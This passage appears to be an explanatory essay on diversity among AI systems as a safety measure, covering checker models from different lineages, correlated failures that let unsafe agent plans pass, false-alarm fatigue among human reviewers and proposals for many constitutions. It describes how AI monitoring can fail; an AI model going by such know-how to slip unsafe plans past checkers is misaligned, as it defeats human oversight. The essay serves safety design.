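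A checker from a different lineage can catch flaws that a copy would miss. Gradient Institute (2026) warns that when similar AI agents fail together, it can look like genuine agreement. Suppose 10% of an agent's plans are unsafe, and a checking model approves every safe plan and 20% of the unsafe ones. An approved plan then has a 2.2% chance of being unsafe. If a second, independent checker also approves it, the chance falls to 0.4%. If the second checker is a copy that makes the same judgements, the chance stays at 2.2%. The safety techniques that Dung and Mai compared likewise add less protection when they fail together.

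Using a checker from a different company is not enough to ensure that it fails differently from the model it checks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how much a group of models differ. It recommends comparing how the models behave and testing whether that comparison predicts actual failures. Both steps take time and money.

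A checker with different values will also object to some good plans. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the checker wrongly objects to 2% of them, staff will have to review about 20 false alarms a day. They may start approving everything without looking.

AI systems could also share a few firm limits and otherwise have varied values. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* takes the case for variety furthest, proposing that each leading lab train many kinds of AI on different constitutions to reduce risk, gain political legitimacy and avoid fixing one set of values permanently. This would protect against a mistake in one constitution, but much less against a flaw in a base model or training method that all of a lab's systems share.

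Public opinion gives another reason for variety. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 1,649 people in the United States to make trade-offs between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Each value was the priority of fewer than a third of them. The researchers also measured the default priorities of 23 leading models. They calculated that with just two models, one devoted to honesty and one to autonomy, the average gap between what people want and the best model available would be 47% smaller than with all 23. That result is about satisfying users, not preventing disasters, but it suggests that a few deliberately different models can provide more variety than many similar ones.

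*From Application-Layer Simulation to Native Meta-Architecture* (2026) argues that varied systems could be as safe as uniform ones if they all obey strict ethical limits, keep full records of how they change, allow people to reverse those changes and restrict high-risk operations. It says that variety would make monitoring and auditing more complicated, and that only evidence can show whether the benefits outweigh the added complexity.

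The shared limits would be a small monoculture, because a mistake in one of them would affect every system. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the list of limits short and test it harder than anything else. A short list is also easier for rival governments to agree on, but it leaves more kinds of harm to each lineage's judgement.
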